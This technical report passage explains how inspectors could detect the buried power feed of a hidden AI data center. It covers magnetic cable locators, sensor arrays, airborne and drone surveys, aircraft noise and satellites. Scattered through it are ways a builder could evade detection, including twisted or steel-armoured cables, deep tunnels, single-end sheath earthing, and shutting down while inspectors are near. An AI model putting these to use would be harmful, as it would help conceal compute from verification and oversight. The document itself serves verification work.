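Utility crews find live cables by their magnetic field every day. Before digging, a worker sweeps the ground with a cable locator, a hand-held receiver with one or more coils that gives a louder tone as it gets closer to an alternating current. The US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Underground Utilities* describes two methods. In passive location, the receiver picks up the power-frequency field of the cable's own load. In active location, a transmitter puts a signal onto the line, so the method also works for metal pipes and for cables that carry no current. Someone looking for an undeclared power feed would mostly have to use passive location, since a transmitter is most effective when the crew can reach some part of the line and connect to it.

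### Position and depth from two coils

A coil responds only to the part of a field that points along its axis. Directly above a cable, the field is horizontal and at right angles to the cable. A coil whose axis points that way reads strongest there, and a coil with a vertical axis reads zero. Locators use these effects in their peak and null modes, according to the National Academies' *Utility Locating Technologies*. Because a coil with a horizontal axis misses any cable parallel to that axis, FHWA advises crews to sweep in two perpendicular directions, typically along lines 1.5 metres apart.

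A second coil, mounted above the first, gives the depth. Afrasiabi, Rahimzadeh and Keshavarzi (2025), in *Advances in electromagnetic techniques for subsurface infrastructure detection*, a review of the field, state the usual formula:

D = d × A₁ / (A₂ − A₁)

Here D is the distance from the lower coil down to the cable, d is the distance between the coils, and A₁ and A₂ are the readings of the upper and lower coils. The formula follows from the single-wire law, which makes A₁ proportional to 1/(D + d) and A₂ proportional to 1/D. If the coils are 0.4 metres apart and the upper coil's reading is 75 percent of the lower coil's, the cable is 1.2 metres below the lower coil.

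This calculation assumes that net current produces the field. The field of a perfectly balanced circuit falls with the square of distance, so the formula gives less than half the true depth. With the same coils and a balanced circuit 1.2 metres deep, it gives 0.51 metres. A searcher can't detect this error from two readings, but can by adding a third coil at another height to measure how steeply the field falls. That measurement is also useful because a slow fall above a feed means that net current dominates the field, and a sensor much farther away could also pick it up.

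FHWA puts the effective depth of cable locators at about 3 metres in ideal soil, and the National Academies give a maximum of about 6 metres, with less being more common. These limits are a poor guide to how deep a power feed would have to be to escape detection, because they cover active location, which uses frequencies up to 480 kilohertz that soil absorbs far more strongly than 50 hertz. Crews also need to place a cable to within a few tens of centimetres among its neighbours, whereas a searcher first needs only to know that it exists. The balanced current of a 50-megawatt feed at 33 kilovolts in a tunnel 30 metres down would still produce about 24 nanotesla at the surface, and a net current 1 percent as large would produce 58 nanotesla. Fields of this size are easy to measure in open country but not in a town. EMFs.info's *Underground transmission cables* notes that the surface field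 above such tunnels is often lower than the background from other sources.

### Cables that a locator misses

Passive location fails when a cable carries too little current. A street-lighting cable gives no signal by day, and neither does the supply to a building that draws almost no current. A data center that trains models around the clock is much easier to detect, although its operator could shut it down while inspectors were nearby. A cable that carries direct current has no power-frequency field at any load.

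Some high-voltage cables are hard to detect even when heavily loaded, because their three currents balance so well. This is the more serious problem for a search, since a large site is likely to be fed by such a cable. The National Academies also report that locators with the same frequencies and similar-looking antennas differed in their ability to detect a given line, and warn that unmarked ground may still have something buried beneath it.

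### Twisting, armour and bonded sheaths

Measurements by del-Pino-López and colleagues show how a cable's construction affects its field. They hung a 132-kilovolt armoured cable 1.24 metres above a laboratory floor, passed a 50-hertz current of 745 amperes through each core, and took readings along four lines with a meter that resolves 10 nanotesla. They then compared the readings with a three-dimensional computer model.

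Twisting has the largest effect at a distance. The cores of this cable make a full turn every 2.8 metres. A sensor close to the cable is exposed mainly to the nearest stretch, where one core is closer than the others. A sensor several metres away is exposed to several turns at once, and over a full turn each core is nearer for as much of the length as the others, so the small remainder that survives in a straight cable cancels too. Beyond about half a turn's length, the field of a perfectly balanced twisted circuit falls roughly as

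B ∝ exp(−2πr / p)

where p is the length of one turn. For p = 2.8 metres, every extra metre reduces the field about ninefold. *ELF magnetic fields from nonarmoured multi-core power cables* supports this by experiment: its model, which measurements confirmed, has a field that declines even faster than exponentially.

Calculated without the armour, the field 2 metres from the 745-ampere cable is about 0.7 microtesla if the cores are twisted and 4.2 microtesla if they are parallel. At 5 metres, the twisted cable produces less than 1 nanotesla and the parallel one about 675. The field from balanced currents in the twisted cable falls below the meter's 10-nanotesla threshold before 4 metres. But a net current of 3 amperes, the upper limit for the current that del-Pino-López and colleagues found in the armour, would produce a field above 10 nanotesla out to 60 metres.

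Their measured and calculated fields mostly agreed to within 20 percent, but the gap widened with distance. They attributed this partly to the meter's resolution and partly to a slight imbalance among the phase currents, which was enough to disturb the distant field even in a laboratory.

Steel armour draws part of the field into itself. In simulations of a 220-kilovolt cable, del-Pino-López and colleagues found that a single layer of steel wires halved the field outside, and a double layer reduced it by a factor of 2.7. With plastic in place of half the wires, the field fell by a factor of only 1.4, and non-magnetic armour made no difference. In the 132-kilovolt cable, the field half a metre away was about half as strong when the armour wires and the cores twisted in opposite directions as when they twisted in the same direction.

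A builder could get this protection with little extra power loss. Replacing non-magnetic armour with a double steel layer raised the 220-kilovolt cable's resistance by about a fifth. At the cable's full rated current of 655 amperes, this adds about 14 kilowatts of heat per kilometre, on a circuit that can carry about 250 megawatts. But armour, like an iron pipe, does little to reduce the field of a net current.

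When engineers connect the metal sheaths around a cable's cores at both ends, an arrangement called solid bonding, the core currents induce currents in the sheaths. Del-Pino-López and colleagues measured 187 amperes in the sheaths, a quarter of the current in the cores. The three sheath currents nearly cancel, as the core currents do, so their net current is much smaller. The sheath currents also weaken the distant field less than their size suggests, because they are almost a quarter of a cycle out of step with the currents they oppose. A simple circuit calculation gives a reduction of about 3 percent at 50 hertz. At 120 hertz, where the sheaths carried 136 amperes against 304 in the cores, the same calculation gives about 11 percent. Bonded sheaths therefore suppress harmonics somewhat more than the power frequency.

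### Fields of cables in service

Industry figures for ordinary buried cables show that voltage is a poor guide to the strength of the magnetic field. The table combines typical values from two EMFs.info pages, one on distribution cables and one, *Low voltage distribution*, on the cables that supply homes.

| Cable | Directly above | 10 m to the side | 20 m to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 kV, three cables in a row | 9.62 µT | 0.38 µT | 0.10 µT |
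| 132 kV, three cables in a triangle | 2.38 µT | 0.09 µT | 0.02 µT |
| 11 kV, twisted cores, net current only | 0.75 µT | 0.11 µT | 0.06 µT |
| Low-voltage street cable, net current of 4 A | 0.5 µT | 0.07 µT | 0.04 µT |

Directly overhead, the 132-kilovolt cables laid in a triangle produce almost five times the field of the street cable. Twenty metres to the side, they produce half the field of the street cable. Someone walking over the 132-kilovolt feed would notice it easily, but someone on the next street might measure mostly the supply to the houses.

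Subsea cables are the best-studied twisted-core cables in service, because biologists want to know whether their fields disturb marine animals. In *Persistent Magnetic Fields from Subsea HVAC Cables*, Caradonna, Sigray and colleagues compared measured fields with the theory of twisted conductors. The theory fell well short of reproducing the measurements, so they had to add an empirical component, which dominates far from the cable. They found that fields from the alternating-current cables that bring wind power ashore can extend almost 100 metres, eight times as far as earlier estimates, and they question whether twisting suppresses the field as well as engineers assume.

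A net current in the armour or the surrounding water would produce such a component, since its field falls slowly with distance and twisting does not affect it. If this is the explanation, a buried feed on land with the same net current should be detectable from farther away, because the skin depth at 50 hertz is only about 30 metres in seawater, against hundreds in ordinary soil. In any case, 100 metres is not a limit for a sensitive magnetometer, because that distance reflects a concern with animals rather than the smallest field an instrument can resolve.

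### Net currents in real circuits

Engineers rarely publish the net currents that determine how far away a feed can be detected. The best British figure comes from National Grid, which sampled underground low-voltage circuits in urban areas. According to EMFs.info, the net current where the circuits left the substation averaged 3.6 amperes, or 15 percent of the current in the neutral conductor.

That 15 percent does not apply to a data center's feed. A low-voltage circuit has a neutral conductor that carries current back to the substation and, in British practice, is connected to the earth at many points. Some of the returning current leaves the cable at those points and travels through the ground or pipes. A high-voltage feed to a single customer normally has three phase conductors and no neutral, so its load current cannot leave the cable this way.

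The cable's sheath can still provide a path for other currents. If the sheath is earthed at both ends, stray current from neighbouring circuits may flow along it. Unequal spacing of the phase conductors can also drive a current around the loop that the sheath forms with the ground. Some of the net current on a hidden site's feed might therefore be unrelated to the site's own load. That current would help a searcher find the cable, but it would be a misleading record of when the machines run. A builder could block both currents by earthing the sheath at one end only, although a long cable would then need breaks in the sheath to keep the sheath voltage safe.

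In absolute terms, the values are close together: 3.6 amperes in the street circuits, about 5.5 implied by the field of the 11-kilovolt cable, and less than 3 in the laboratory. They come from very different circuits, so the agreement may be partly chance. All are below the 8.75 amperes assumed for the 50-megawatt site, so the range against a background of 10 nanotesla may be closer to 60 metres than to 170.

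### The Southampton array

The operator of a hand-held locator has to interpret a rising and falling tone. Mapping the Underworld, a British research project that aimed to locate every buried pipe and cable without digging, tried to replace that judgement with calculation. The University of Southampton led the work on passive magnetic sensors, which began with a single coil. *Design and testing of an induction coil for measuring the magnetic fields* (Wang, Lewin and colleagues, 2010) describes how the coil was used to detect the 50-hertz fields of power cables from a pavement.

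*Detection and Location of Underground Power Cable using Magnetic Field Technologies* describes the next step, a frame with seven coils. The team moved it through 16 positions over a 3-metre by 3-metre square in a campus car park, where the university's map showed one isolated cable. For each possible position of a long, straight, horizontal cable, a computer calculated what every coil should have measured and compared this with the actual readings. The best positions agreed with the map and left a mismatch of 4 to 5 percent, which measures how well the model fits the readings, not the error in depth.

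An array of many coils measures more of the field than a locator does. Two coils are enough to calculate one distance, if the cable lies directly below and the single-wire law holds. Many coils at different heights and angles give more readings than there are unknowns, so a poor fit shows a problem with the assumed arrangement. But each additional cable adds unknowns, and in *Detection and location of underground cables using magnetic field measurements*, Goddard, Wang and colleagues (2012) reported useful results only for uncluttered places.

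A trial in Edinburgh measured a circuit closer to the kind of feed that a large data center would need. The University of Southampton's *Tony Davies High Voltage Lab invited by Prysmian to validate cable location* (2013) describes Jack Hunter taking an array of 24 coils to a live 275-kilovolt double circuit running 7.7 kilometres from the edge of the city to its centre. The cables generally lie in triangular groups 825 millimetres below the road. The array recorded the field at several places for ten cycles of the current, or 0.2 seconds. The trial showed that the equipment could record a high-voltage circuit's field from street level, but it did not compare estimated depth with true depth. That was left for the next stage, which first needed a model of how the cables were arranged, and searchers looking for a concealed feed would have to guess that arrangement.

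*3D Buried Utility Location Using A Marching-Cross-Section Algorithm for Multi-Sensor Data Fusion* (Dou, Wei and colleagues, 2016) describes a later trial in a car park of about 30 by 20 metres at a Southampton hall of residence. The survey used five kinds of sensor, including a passive array that had grown to 27 coils. A contractor then dug 12 pits, to a depth of around a metre, to check the results. Ground-penetrating radar alone had correctly located 64 percent of the length of the pipes and cables, with an average error of 0.25 metres. Adding the passive array raised the share to 68 percent and reduced the error to 0.23 metres. Using all five kinds of sensor raised the share to 92 percent and reduced the error to 0.20 metres.

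The small gain from the passive array understates its value, because the array covered only about 8 by 5 metres of the site and cannot normally detect pipes. For the same reason, the errors are those of the combined system and do not show how accurately the array alone measures depth. The trial is better evidence that a live cable can be distinguished from other buried metal. Dou and colleagues note that the array can sometimes detect currents that a cable induces in a nearby pipe, but that these are usually too weak.

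The technique has advanced less since then than the Southampton trials might suggest. In their 2025 review, Afrasiabi and colleagues found that few older locators can record data, that the newer ones that can have limited processing, and that few studies of logged readings have been published. They describe current approaches as limited to areas with single power cables. A search team would therefore probably have to assemble its own system from ordinary scientific magnetometers, recorders and satellite positioning equipment.

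### Crossing and following a feed

Instead of searching the whole area around a suspected site, a ground team could walk or drive a closed loop around it and look for peaks in the magnetic field at the power frequency, since any feed from outside has to cross the loop. A circular loop with a radius of one kilometre is 6.3 kilometres long and takes less than two hours to walk where the terrain allows. The team would compare the peaks with maps of known lines and investigate any peak that did not match one. With two sensors, one above the other, the team could immediately tell buried cables from overhead lines, because the field is stronger at the lower sensor over a buried cable and at the upper sensor under an overhead line.

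The survey would resemble one that Gill, Hutchison and colleagues describe in *FLOWERS* (2025), made where cables from offshore wind farms come ashore in Britain. They carried two magnetometers, one half a metre above the other, across the estimated routes of cables at 33 to 220 kilovolts. They recorded for 30 seconds at each of seven distances between 100 and 10 metres from the cable, and then at every metre close to it. They knew roughly where the cables were and had data on the power flowing through them. A search team would have neither, and would need closely spaced readings all the way round the loop.

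A vehicle could take these readings without stopping. If a cable lies a metre deep and the sensor is a metre above the road, the peak is about 7 metres wide at half its height for a net current, and 4 metres for a balanced circuit of parallel cables. At 36 kilometres an hour, the sensor crosses the peak in 0.7 or 0.4 seconds, both longer than the Southampton array needed for one recording. A twisted cable has a narrower peak and would require a slower pass. The signal is strong enough at 2 metres, where even the perfectly balanced twisted cable produces several hundred nanotesla and 3 amperes of net current produce 300. The team would have to measure the vehicle's own electrical noise and mount the sensors well away from its engine and electronics.

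Once the team had found an unexplained cable, it could trace the route as utility crews do. FHWA advises the operator to find the strongest signal, mark the spot, sweep around it to establish the direction, and repeat this along the line. The cable should lead to a substation or an overhead line in one direction, and may lead to an ordinary factory, a pumping station or the hidden site in the other. Changes in load can help distinguish neighbouring cables because, as the National Academies point out, each cable's signal varies with its own customers' demand.

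Inspectors with the right to enter the substation would have a much better method. They could attach a transmitter to each outgoing cable in turn and trace a signal at a frequency the grid does not use, which would remove most of the clutter. The signal can still jump to other buried metal, and the National Academies recommend lower frequencies to reduce this. The method also works on cables the operator has switched off.

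The cable is harder to trace where it enters a hillside. As its depth below the sensor increases from 2 to 50 metres, the field of a 3-ampere net current drops from 300 to 12 nanotesla and its peak widens from 7 to about 170 metres. At 50 metres, the team could give only an approximate route. If the feed runs through a deep tunnel all the way from a legitimate substation, there may be no shallow stretch to detect, and a site with its own generator has no external feed.

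## Sensing power lines from helicopters, drones, survey aircraft and satellites

An aircraft can cross fences, rivers and slopes that stop a ground team, but it has to fly at a safe height, where the feed's field is weaker. For the 33-kilovolt feed in the 50-megawatt example, buried a metre deep, the author calculates that the balanced current produces about 22 nanotesla at thirty metres above the ground, and the 1 percent net current about 56. If the feed is a twisted cable with a net current of 3 amperes, the field is about 19 nanotesla. Each of these fields is at least roughly two thousand times the noise of an ordinary fluxgate after one second of measurement. A low-flying aircraft should therefore be able to detect the feed, unless its own motion and electrical equipment swamp the signal.

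### Warning receivers and drones

Many airborne power-line sensors are meant to help pilots avoid wires. *Helicopter electronic system for detecting electric power lines during landing*, a 1999 US patent, describes a receiver mounted under the front of a helicopter with four Hall-effect sensors, which are chips that produce a voltage when a magnetic field pushes their current sideways. A filter keeps the 60-hertz part of the signal, and a light and a buzzer warn the pilot when that part exceeds a set level. The patent leaves that level, and therefore the warning distance, to later field tests. The receiver responds only to magnetic fields, so a buried cable could set it off, but only at close range because Hall sensors are far less sensitive than fluxgates.

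*Method of Autonomous Power Line Detection, Avoidance, Navigation, and Inspection* (Hull and Adelman, 2017), a patent application from the US Army Research Laboratory, combines magnetic and electric field sensors on a drone or helicopter. The default alarm levels are 1,000 volts per metre for the electric field and 0.1 amperes per metre for the magnetic field, which equals 126 nanotesla in air. The average British transmission line produces about 126 nanotesla at 100 metres. The example feed reaches that level only within about 14 metres, whether the field comes from its balanced or its net current. A searcher could set the alarm much lower.

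The system also reacts when either field changes by more than 5 percent per metre along the flight path, or by more than 10 percent per metre from one wingtip to the other. A field that falls with the square of distance changes by 5 percent per metre when the source is 40 metres away, and the field of a net current does so at 20 metres. These percentages don't depend on how much current the line carries, so a weak feed triggers the alarm at the same distance as a strong one, provided that its field exceeds the background.

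This system's electric field sensors would miss a buried cable, because the cable's metal sheath blocks the electric field. Hull and Adelman use both fields to reduce false alarms, since trees and buildings distort electric fields, while rails and bridges distort magnetic ones. But a drone that required both fields before reporting a line would ignore a buried feed even if its magnetic sensors detected it. To follow a line, their method multiplies the electric and magnetic fields to obtain the Poynting vector, which runs along the line and points towards the load. A drone could follow an overhead line towards a hidden site this way, but would lose the direction where the line goes underground. A searcher would do better to compare the two fields, because a strong magnetic field with hardly any electric field suggests a buried cable.

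With support from a US Air Force contract, the American company Raytheon BBN patented a system that relies mainly on the magnetic field. *Remote passive detection of failed power lines* (Dorfman, Coleman and colleagues, 2011) describes using it from a low-flying aircraft to find broken lines after storms, including underground and underwater cables. A three-axis sensor measures the field, and a computer combines the readings with the aircraft's position and a map of the line to estimate the current in each conductor. The computer can also calculate the field expected from a particular fault, such as the failure of one phase, and check whether the readings match.

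The patent gives no detection distance or test results to support its claim that the method covers underground cables. The method also depends on the operator knowing where the line runs. Dorfman and colleagues propose injecting a distinctive current at a substation to tell neighbouring lines apart. This would let inspectors with access to the substation trace a cable from the air instead of on foot.

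Drones have since made such measurements cheaper. *Induction Magnetometer transported by UAV for power lines monitoring* (Korepanov, Pronenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a light three-axis induction coil that a Ukrainian group built for drones. The package includes a tiltmeter and a satellite positioning antenna, so each reading comes with the sensor's tilt and position. The group wanted to map sagging or broken wires, leaking current and damaged towers. The coil responds to current, so it could in principle detect a buried cable, but the published abstract does not report its noise or range.

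In a flight test in Zagreb, Vasiljević, Martinović and colleagues (2022, *Validation of two-wire power line UAV localization*) calculated a drone's position from magnetic readings alone, about as accurately as high-precision satellite positioning would. They stretched two 6-metre wires across a room, 40 centimetres apart, and ran 31 amperes at 50 hertz through each. A pilot flew a drone with four small magnetometers around the wires while 13 cameras tracked its true position. The team knew the current and the spacing of the wires, and both wires carried current in the same direction, so the fields did not cancel as they do in a three-phase circuit. At one metre, the two wires produce roughly 12 microtesla, more than 200 times the field of the example feed's net current at a height of 30 metres, so the test gives little evidence of how far away a drone could detect a power line. The team's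 processing method is more useful for a search. They fitted a 50-hertz wave to a short run of readings instead of analysing a full second of data, which reduces the blurring as a sensor moves.

### The power-line channel of a survey aircraft

Mining companies and geological surveys already fly over large areas with equipment that records magnetic signals at the power frequency, 50 or 60 hertz. In an electromagnetic survey, a helicopter or aeroplane carries a transmitter whose alternating or pulsed magnetic field drives currents in the ground. A receiver measures the field these currents produce, which depends on how well the rock conducts electricity. Power lines interfere with the readings, so many systems record the strength of the power-frequency signal in a separate channel to show which data may be unreliable.

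Geoscience BC's *SkyTEM Survey* (2016) explains how one such channel works. In summer 2015, a helicopter carried a large frame with a transmitter loop and receiver coils over northeastern British Columbia. The nominal height was 30 metres, but the pilots flew higher over forests and power lines. After each of the weaker transmitter pulses, the system recorded the ground's decaying response in a series of time windows. Software then calculated the strength of the 60-hertz component in the readings from the last window. On the resulting map, warm colours marked power lines.

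The map shows relative strength, not values in nanotesla. Geoscience BC warns that the values are not corrected for the height or tilt of the frame, so two neighbouring flight lines may show different values for the same power line. The system also samples too slowly to exclude every other frequency, so some can appear as 60 hertz. Where a power line is present, though, its signal usually dominates.

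The coil behind this channel measures only the vertical field. Like a cable locator in null mode, it would read zero directly above a buried cable and peak on either side. At 30 metres above the ground, it would record two peaks of about 28 nanotesla from the example feed, 62 metres apart. This separation is twice the vertical distance from the sensor to the cable, so an analyst who knew the sensor's height above the ground precisely could estimate the cable's depth.

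Airborne surveys have recorded power-line signals for decades. The US Geological Survey (USGS) published 60-hertz profiles as separate map sheets for a late-1980s survey of the Getchell Trend, a gold-mining district in Nevada. A later USGS data release includes the power-line channel as a grid that anyone can plot. Sander Geophysics' *Frequency-Domain EM Survey System* lists a power-line monitor among the equipment on a twin-engined aeroplane. A USGS history describes an early airborne receiver that used power-line fields instead of a transmitter and produced resistivity maps that reached deeper than those made with very-low-frequency radio signals.

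There is less evidence on whether such maps reveal buried cables. We found no published comparison of a power-line channel with the known route of a buried cable. The closest evidence is in *Exploration geophysics and infrastructure*, an Australian review that lists both power lines and the buried cables between wind turbines as problems for geophysical surveys. By calculation, a loaded feed should be easy to detect from 30 metres in open country, but stronger signals could hide it in a town or near a substation's overhead lines. The same review notes that aircraft have to fly higher near power lines and wind farms. This weakens the signal in places where a search would often begin.

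The survey's transmitter can also reveal a cable by driving currents around closed loops. An overhead line with an earthed wire has such loops, formed by the wire, its poles and the ground. In *The effect of power lines on time-domain airborne electromagnetic data*, Kang, Dewar and Knight (2021) predicted that these currents would affect readings up to 174 metres from a line. In the field data, the effect reached only 60 percent of that distance on average, or about 104 metres. They attributed the shortfall to corroded or otherwise degraded earth electrodes.

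A buried supply cable whose sheath is earthed at both ends forms a similar loop with the ground, so a survey might detect it even when the site is switched off. Surveyors normally delete these readings because they want to map rock, but they could be the most useful part of the survey for someone looking for cables.

### Flight hours for 10,000 square kilometres

A survey that USGS commissioned used flight lines 200 metres apart, a speed of 125 kilometres an hour and a sensor height of about 33 metres. At that spacing and speed, covering 10,000 square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than Lebanon, would take 400 hours. With lines 250 metres apart and the SkyTEM helicopter's average speed of 118.5 kilometres an hour, it would take about 340. These hours exclude turns, refuelling, transit and bad weather.

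In practice, a survey of this size takes months. Geoscience BC (2018) reports a survey flown from 28 June to 5 November 2017, with 38,452 kilometres of flight lines 250 metres apart, which corresponds to about 9,600 square kilometres. The SkyTEM survey was faster. It flew 20,999 kilometres in six weeks, and at that pace 40,000 kilometres would take about 12 weeks.

A search for a power feed can use flight lines spaced much farther apart than those in a survey of rock, because the feed is long. A straight cable 5 kilometres long will probably cross at least one flight line even if they are 3 kilometres apart. The chance can be calculated using Buffon's needle, a classic probability problem about how often a needle dropped at random on a ruled floor will touch a line. The next table gives the author's results for a 5-kilometre feed at a random position and angle. Its last two columns give the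 field at the nearest flight line in the worst case, when the feed runs parallel to the lines and midway between them.

| Line spacing | Distance flown | Flight hours | Chance of crossing the feed | Balanced current, worst case | Net current, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 40,000 km | 338 | 98% | 1.3 nT | 13 nT |
| 1 km | 10,000 km | 84 | 94% | 85 pT | 3.1 nT |
| 3 km | 3,333 km | 28 | 80% | 10 pT | 0.6 nT |

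Reducing the spacing between flight lines from 3 kilometres to 250 metres multiplies the flying time by 12 but raises the chance of crossing a feed only from 80 to 98 percent. A sensible plan would start with widely spaced flight lines, then add a second set at right angles to catch most feeds that run parallel to the first.

The machine hall is much harder to find from the air than the feed, provided that the feed runs for kilometres at shallow depth. Suppose the hall is 100 metres underground and its field is 1 nanotesla at 100 metres, as assumed earlier for a transformer. With flight lines 250 metres apart, the nearest pass could be 180 metres from the hall, where the field would be about 0.17 nanotesla. With flight lines 3 kilometres apart, the field at the nearest pass could be as low as 0.3 picotesla.

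Even a coarse search is expensive at the scale of a country. Covering one million square kilometres would take about 2,800 flight hours with lines 3 kilometres apart and 34,000 with lines 250 metres apart. USGS's *System-scale airborne electromagnetic surveys in the lower Mississippi River Valley* (2023) describes a large programme that flew more than 82,000 kilometres of lines between 2018 and 2022, mostly 3 to 6 kilometres apart, over a region of more than 200,000 square kilometres.

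The aircraft would also cross every other loaded cable and line in the area. In a settled region, checking all these signals could take longer than the flying. A search party could save time by starting at substations. A loop with a radius of 2 kilometres around a substation takes about six minutes to fly and crosses every cable that leaves the area, though the substation's overhead lines would mask some of them.

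### Noise from the aircraft

The hardest noise to remove comes from the sensor's rotation in the Earth's field. If the sensor rocks back and forth fifty times a second, the steady field of the Earth looks like a 50-hertz signal. The amplitude is at most the Earth's field multiplied by the angle in radians:

δB ≈ 50,000 nT × δθ

At a height of 30 metres, the example feed's net current produces a field of 56 nanotesla. The sensor would have to rock by 1.1 milliradians to produce a false signal that large, equivalent to moving one end of a metre-long mount by about a millimetre, and a soft mount can prevent that. At a kilometre, rocking by 24 microradians is enough to match the 1.2 nanotesla from the net current, and 0.4 microradians is enough to match the 21 picotesla from the balanced current. Flying low therefore strengthens the signal and means the sensor doesn't have to be held as steady.

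Slow movements are less troublesome. An aircraft that rolls by 3 degrees every two seconds can change a sensor's reading by 2,600 nanotesla, but a filter can separate this half-hertz change from the power frequency. Engines and rotors are more likely to cause vibration at the power frequency. A three-bladed rotor turning 400 times a minute shakes the aircraft 20 times a second, and the third multiple of that rate is 60 hertz, the power frequency in North America. A crew there would have to choose a slightly different rotor speed, if the helicopter allowed it, or analyse a long enough recording to tell the two frequencies apart.

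Dorfman and colleagues use a soft suspension to reduce the vibration that reaches the sensor, and accelerometers to measure what remains. The computer calculates how each movement affects the magnetic reading and subtracts that effect. This works best if the sensor package is stiff, because it can then move in only six ways, along and around each of three axes. They treat electrical interference similarly, using probes to measure the currents in the aircraft's wiring.

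The wiring matters most on a drone, where the sensor sits close to the motors. A current of 20 amperes around a loop of 0.01 square metres, the size of a small notebook page, produces a field of about 20 nanotesla at 1 metre and 0.16 nanotesla at 5 metres. Only the part of the current that fluctuates near the power frequency interferes, and most of a battery's current is steady. Distance is the simplest protection. Vasiljević and colleagues put their sensors as far as they could from the motors and supply cables, and survey helicopters often tow theirs.

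Spacecraft designers use long booms for the same reason. Bennett and colleagues describe the Saturn probe Cassini, which had one magnetometer at the end of an 11-metre boom and another halfway along it. The spacecraft's own field was stronger at the inner sensor, so comparing the two readings helped engineers separate it from the field they wanted to measure. A drone could carry two magnetometers on a tow line in the same way.

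Another option is a total-field magnetometer, which measures the strength of the field regardless of direction. Most atomic magnetometers in geophysical surveys are of this type. Rotating one barely changes its reading, which Dorfman and colleagues cite as the reason earlier airborne surveys used them. However, a small alternating field changes the total strength only if part of it lies along the Earth's field. Directly above a cable that runs from magnetic north to south, the field of the net current points east or west, at right angles to the Earth's, so the sensor would miss it. It would detect the vertical part of the field on either side of the cable.

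### Quantum sensors in the field

Physicists are taking atomic and diamond magnetometers out of shielded laboratories, but recent published tests provide little evidence of how noisy they are in flight. Patel, Kesavaraja C and colleagues (2026) built a total-field rubidium-vapour magnetometer and used it to record human heartbeats without magnetic shielding, as they report in *Magnetocardiography measurements using an optically pumped magnetometer under ambient conditions*. Its noise was below 15 picotesla per root hertz between 1 and 35 hertz, similar to that of a fluxgate. Subtracting a second sensor's reading reduced the noise to below 3 picotesla per root hertz. The instrument was tested only on the ground, and the noise figures cover only frequencies below the power frequency of 50 or 60 hertz.

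*Portable Single-Beam Atomic Total-Field Magnetometer for Stand-off Magnetic Sensing* (2026) describes another ground test, in which a portable atomic sensor detected a moving lift and its counterweight from 10 metres away, where the field changed by about 0.1 microtesla. If the change falls with the cube of distance, as it does for a compact source, it would be about 0.1 nanotesla at 100 metres. We found no published trial from 2025 or 2026 that reports a quantum magnetometer's noise at 50 or 60 hertz aboard a flying drone or aircraft.

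The New York Post reported a much bolder claim in April 2026, after American forces rescued an airman who had come down in southern Iran. It said the CIA had found him with "Ghost Murmur", a secret device that used "long-range quantum magnetometry" and artificial intelligence to detect his heartbeat. Later accounts gave its range as 40 miles. According to Military.com's *Ghost Murmur* (2026), President Trump told reporters that American personnel could see "something moving" on a mountainside from as far as 40 miles away, a remark about seeing movement rather than about a magnetometer.

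The physicists interviewed in Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?* did not believe the story. John Wikswo of Vanderbilt University, who has measured the heart's magnetic field since the 1970s, said that the field is barely detectable 10 centimetres from its source, and would be a thousand times weaker at a metre and a trillion times weaker at a kilometre. Chad Orzel of Union College said that the device would have to filter out signals from the hearts of sheep, dogs and jackrabbits, and doubted that artificial intelligence could recover such a weak signal. Bradley Roth of Oakland University said that researchers take most measurements a few centimetres from the chest in a shielded laboratory, and that measuring the field from a helicopter would be a revolutionary advance.

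*Human Cardiac Measurements with Diamond Magnetometers* (Omar, Benke and colleagues, 2026) is one of the papers in which recording a heartbeat at all is still a research result. Patel and colleagues recorded one without a shielded room, but they also measured at the chest.

By the same arithmetic, a power feed is far easier to detect than a heart. A generous estimate of the heart's field is 100 picotesla at 10 centimetres, which would fall to a ten-billionth of a picotesla at a kilometre. At that distance, the example feed's balanced current produces 21 picotesla, about 200 billion times as much, and its net current produces more still. This is because the feed carries hundreds of amperes over several kilometres, while a heart is a tiny source. The heartbeat story is therefore poor evidence either that a feed cannot be detected or that secret sensors could detect one from tens of kilometres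 away.

Chávez and Yao (2026), in *Quantum's Quietest Branch*, also reject the heartbeat story but argue that quantum magnetometers are ready for the battlefield, where they could map underground areas, find submarines and help aircraft navigate without satellites. A better sensor would do little to help detect power feeds from low altitude, where the main limits are the aircraft's motion and the fields of other lines. Quantum sensors could still help if they made the equipment smaller and lighter, since a small drone can fly lower than a helicopter and is easier to keep electrically quiet.

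### What satellites detect above power grids

Satellites would be ideal for treaty verification because they can pass over any country without permission. The French satellite DEMETER, launched to look for electromagnetic signs of earthquakes, detected power grids from an altitude of about 700 kilometres, recording their signals at 50 and 60 hertz. *Power line harmonic radiation observed by the DEMETER spacecraft* (Němec, Parrot and Santolík, 2015) reports that these signals were much stronger above industrialized areas and matched the frequency of the grid below.

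Chibis-M, a Russian satellite weighing about 40 kilograms, also detected 50/60 Hz power line emissions from about 500 kilometres, using an electric antenna 42 centimetres long. *Power line emission 50/60 Hz and Schumann resonances observed by microsatellite Chibis-M* (Dudkin, Pilipenko and colleagues, 2015) reports noise between 0.04 and 0.2 microvolts per metre per root hertz in the relevant range. The detections were surprising because earlier simulations suggested that the ionosphere would absorb signals at such low frequencies long before they reached the satellite.

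*Electromagnetic Pollution of Near-Earth Space by Power Line Emission* (Pilipenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2021) collects the satellite measurements. Above a transmission line in Brazil, the Chibis-M satellite recorded an electric field of 0.6 to 1 microvolt per metre. On a night pass over Japan in April 2014, it detected 60 hertz and then 50 hertz as it moved from one of the country's two grids to the other. The strongest signal came from the Indian state of Karnataka, a centre of the software industry.

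Both satellites made these detections with electric antennas, but the source is the current in the lines, not their voltage. *Regarding the Theory of Power Lines Emission Propagation to the Space* (Lizunov, Korepanov and Piankova, 2023) shows that a line acts as a magnetic dipole formed by its own current and an opposite image current in the ground. A cable's sheath hides the voltage from a drone's electric sensor, but it would therefore not hide the cable's net current from a satellite. The theory also fits a calculation by Pilipenko and colleagues, in which a hundredfold increase in the ground's conductivity weakens the field in the upper ionosphere about tenfold. By Carson's formula, the return current then flows at a tenth of the depth, which makes the dipole ten times weaker.

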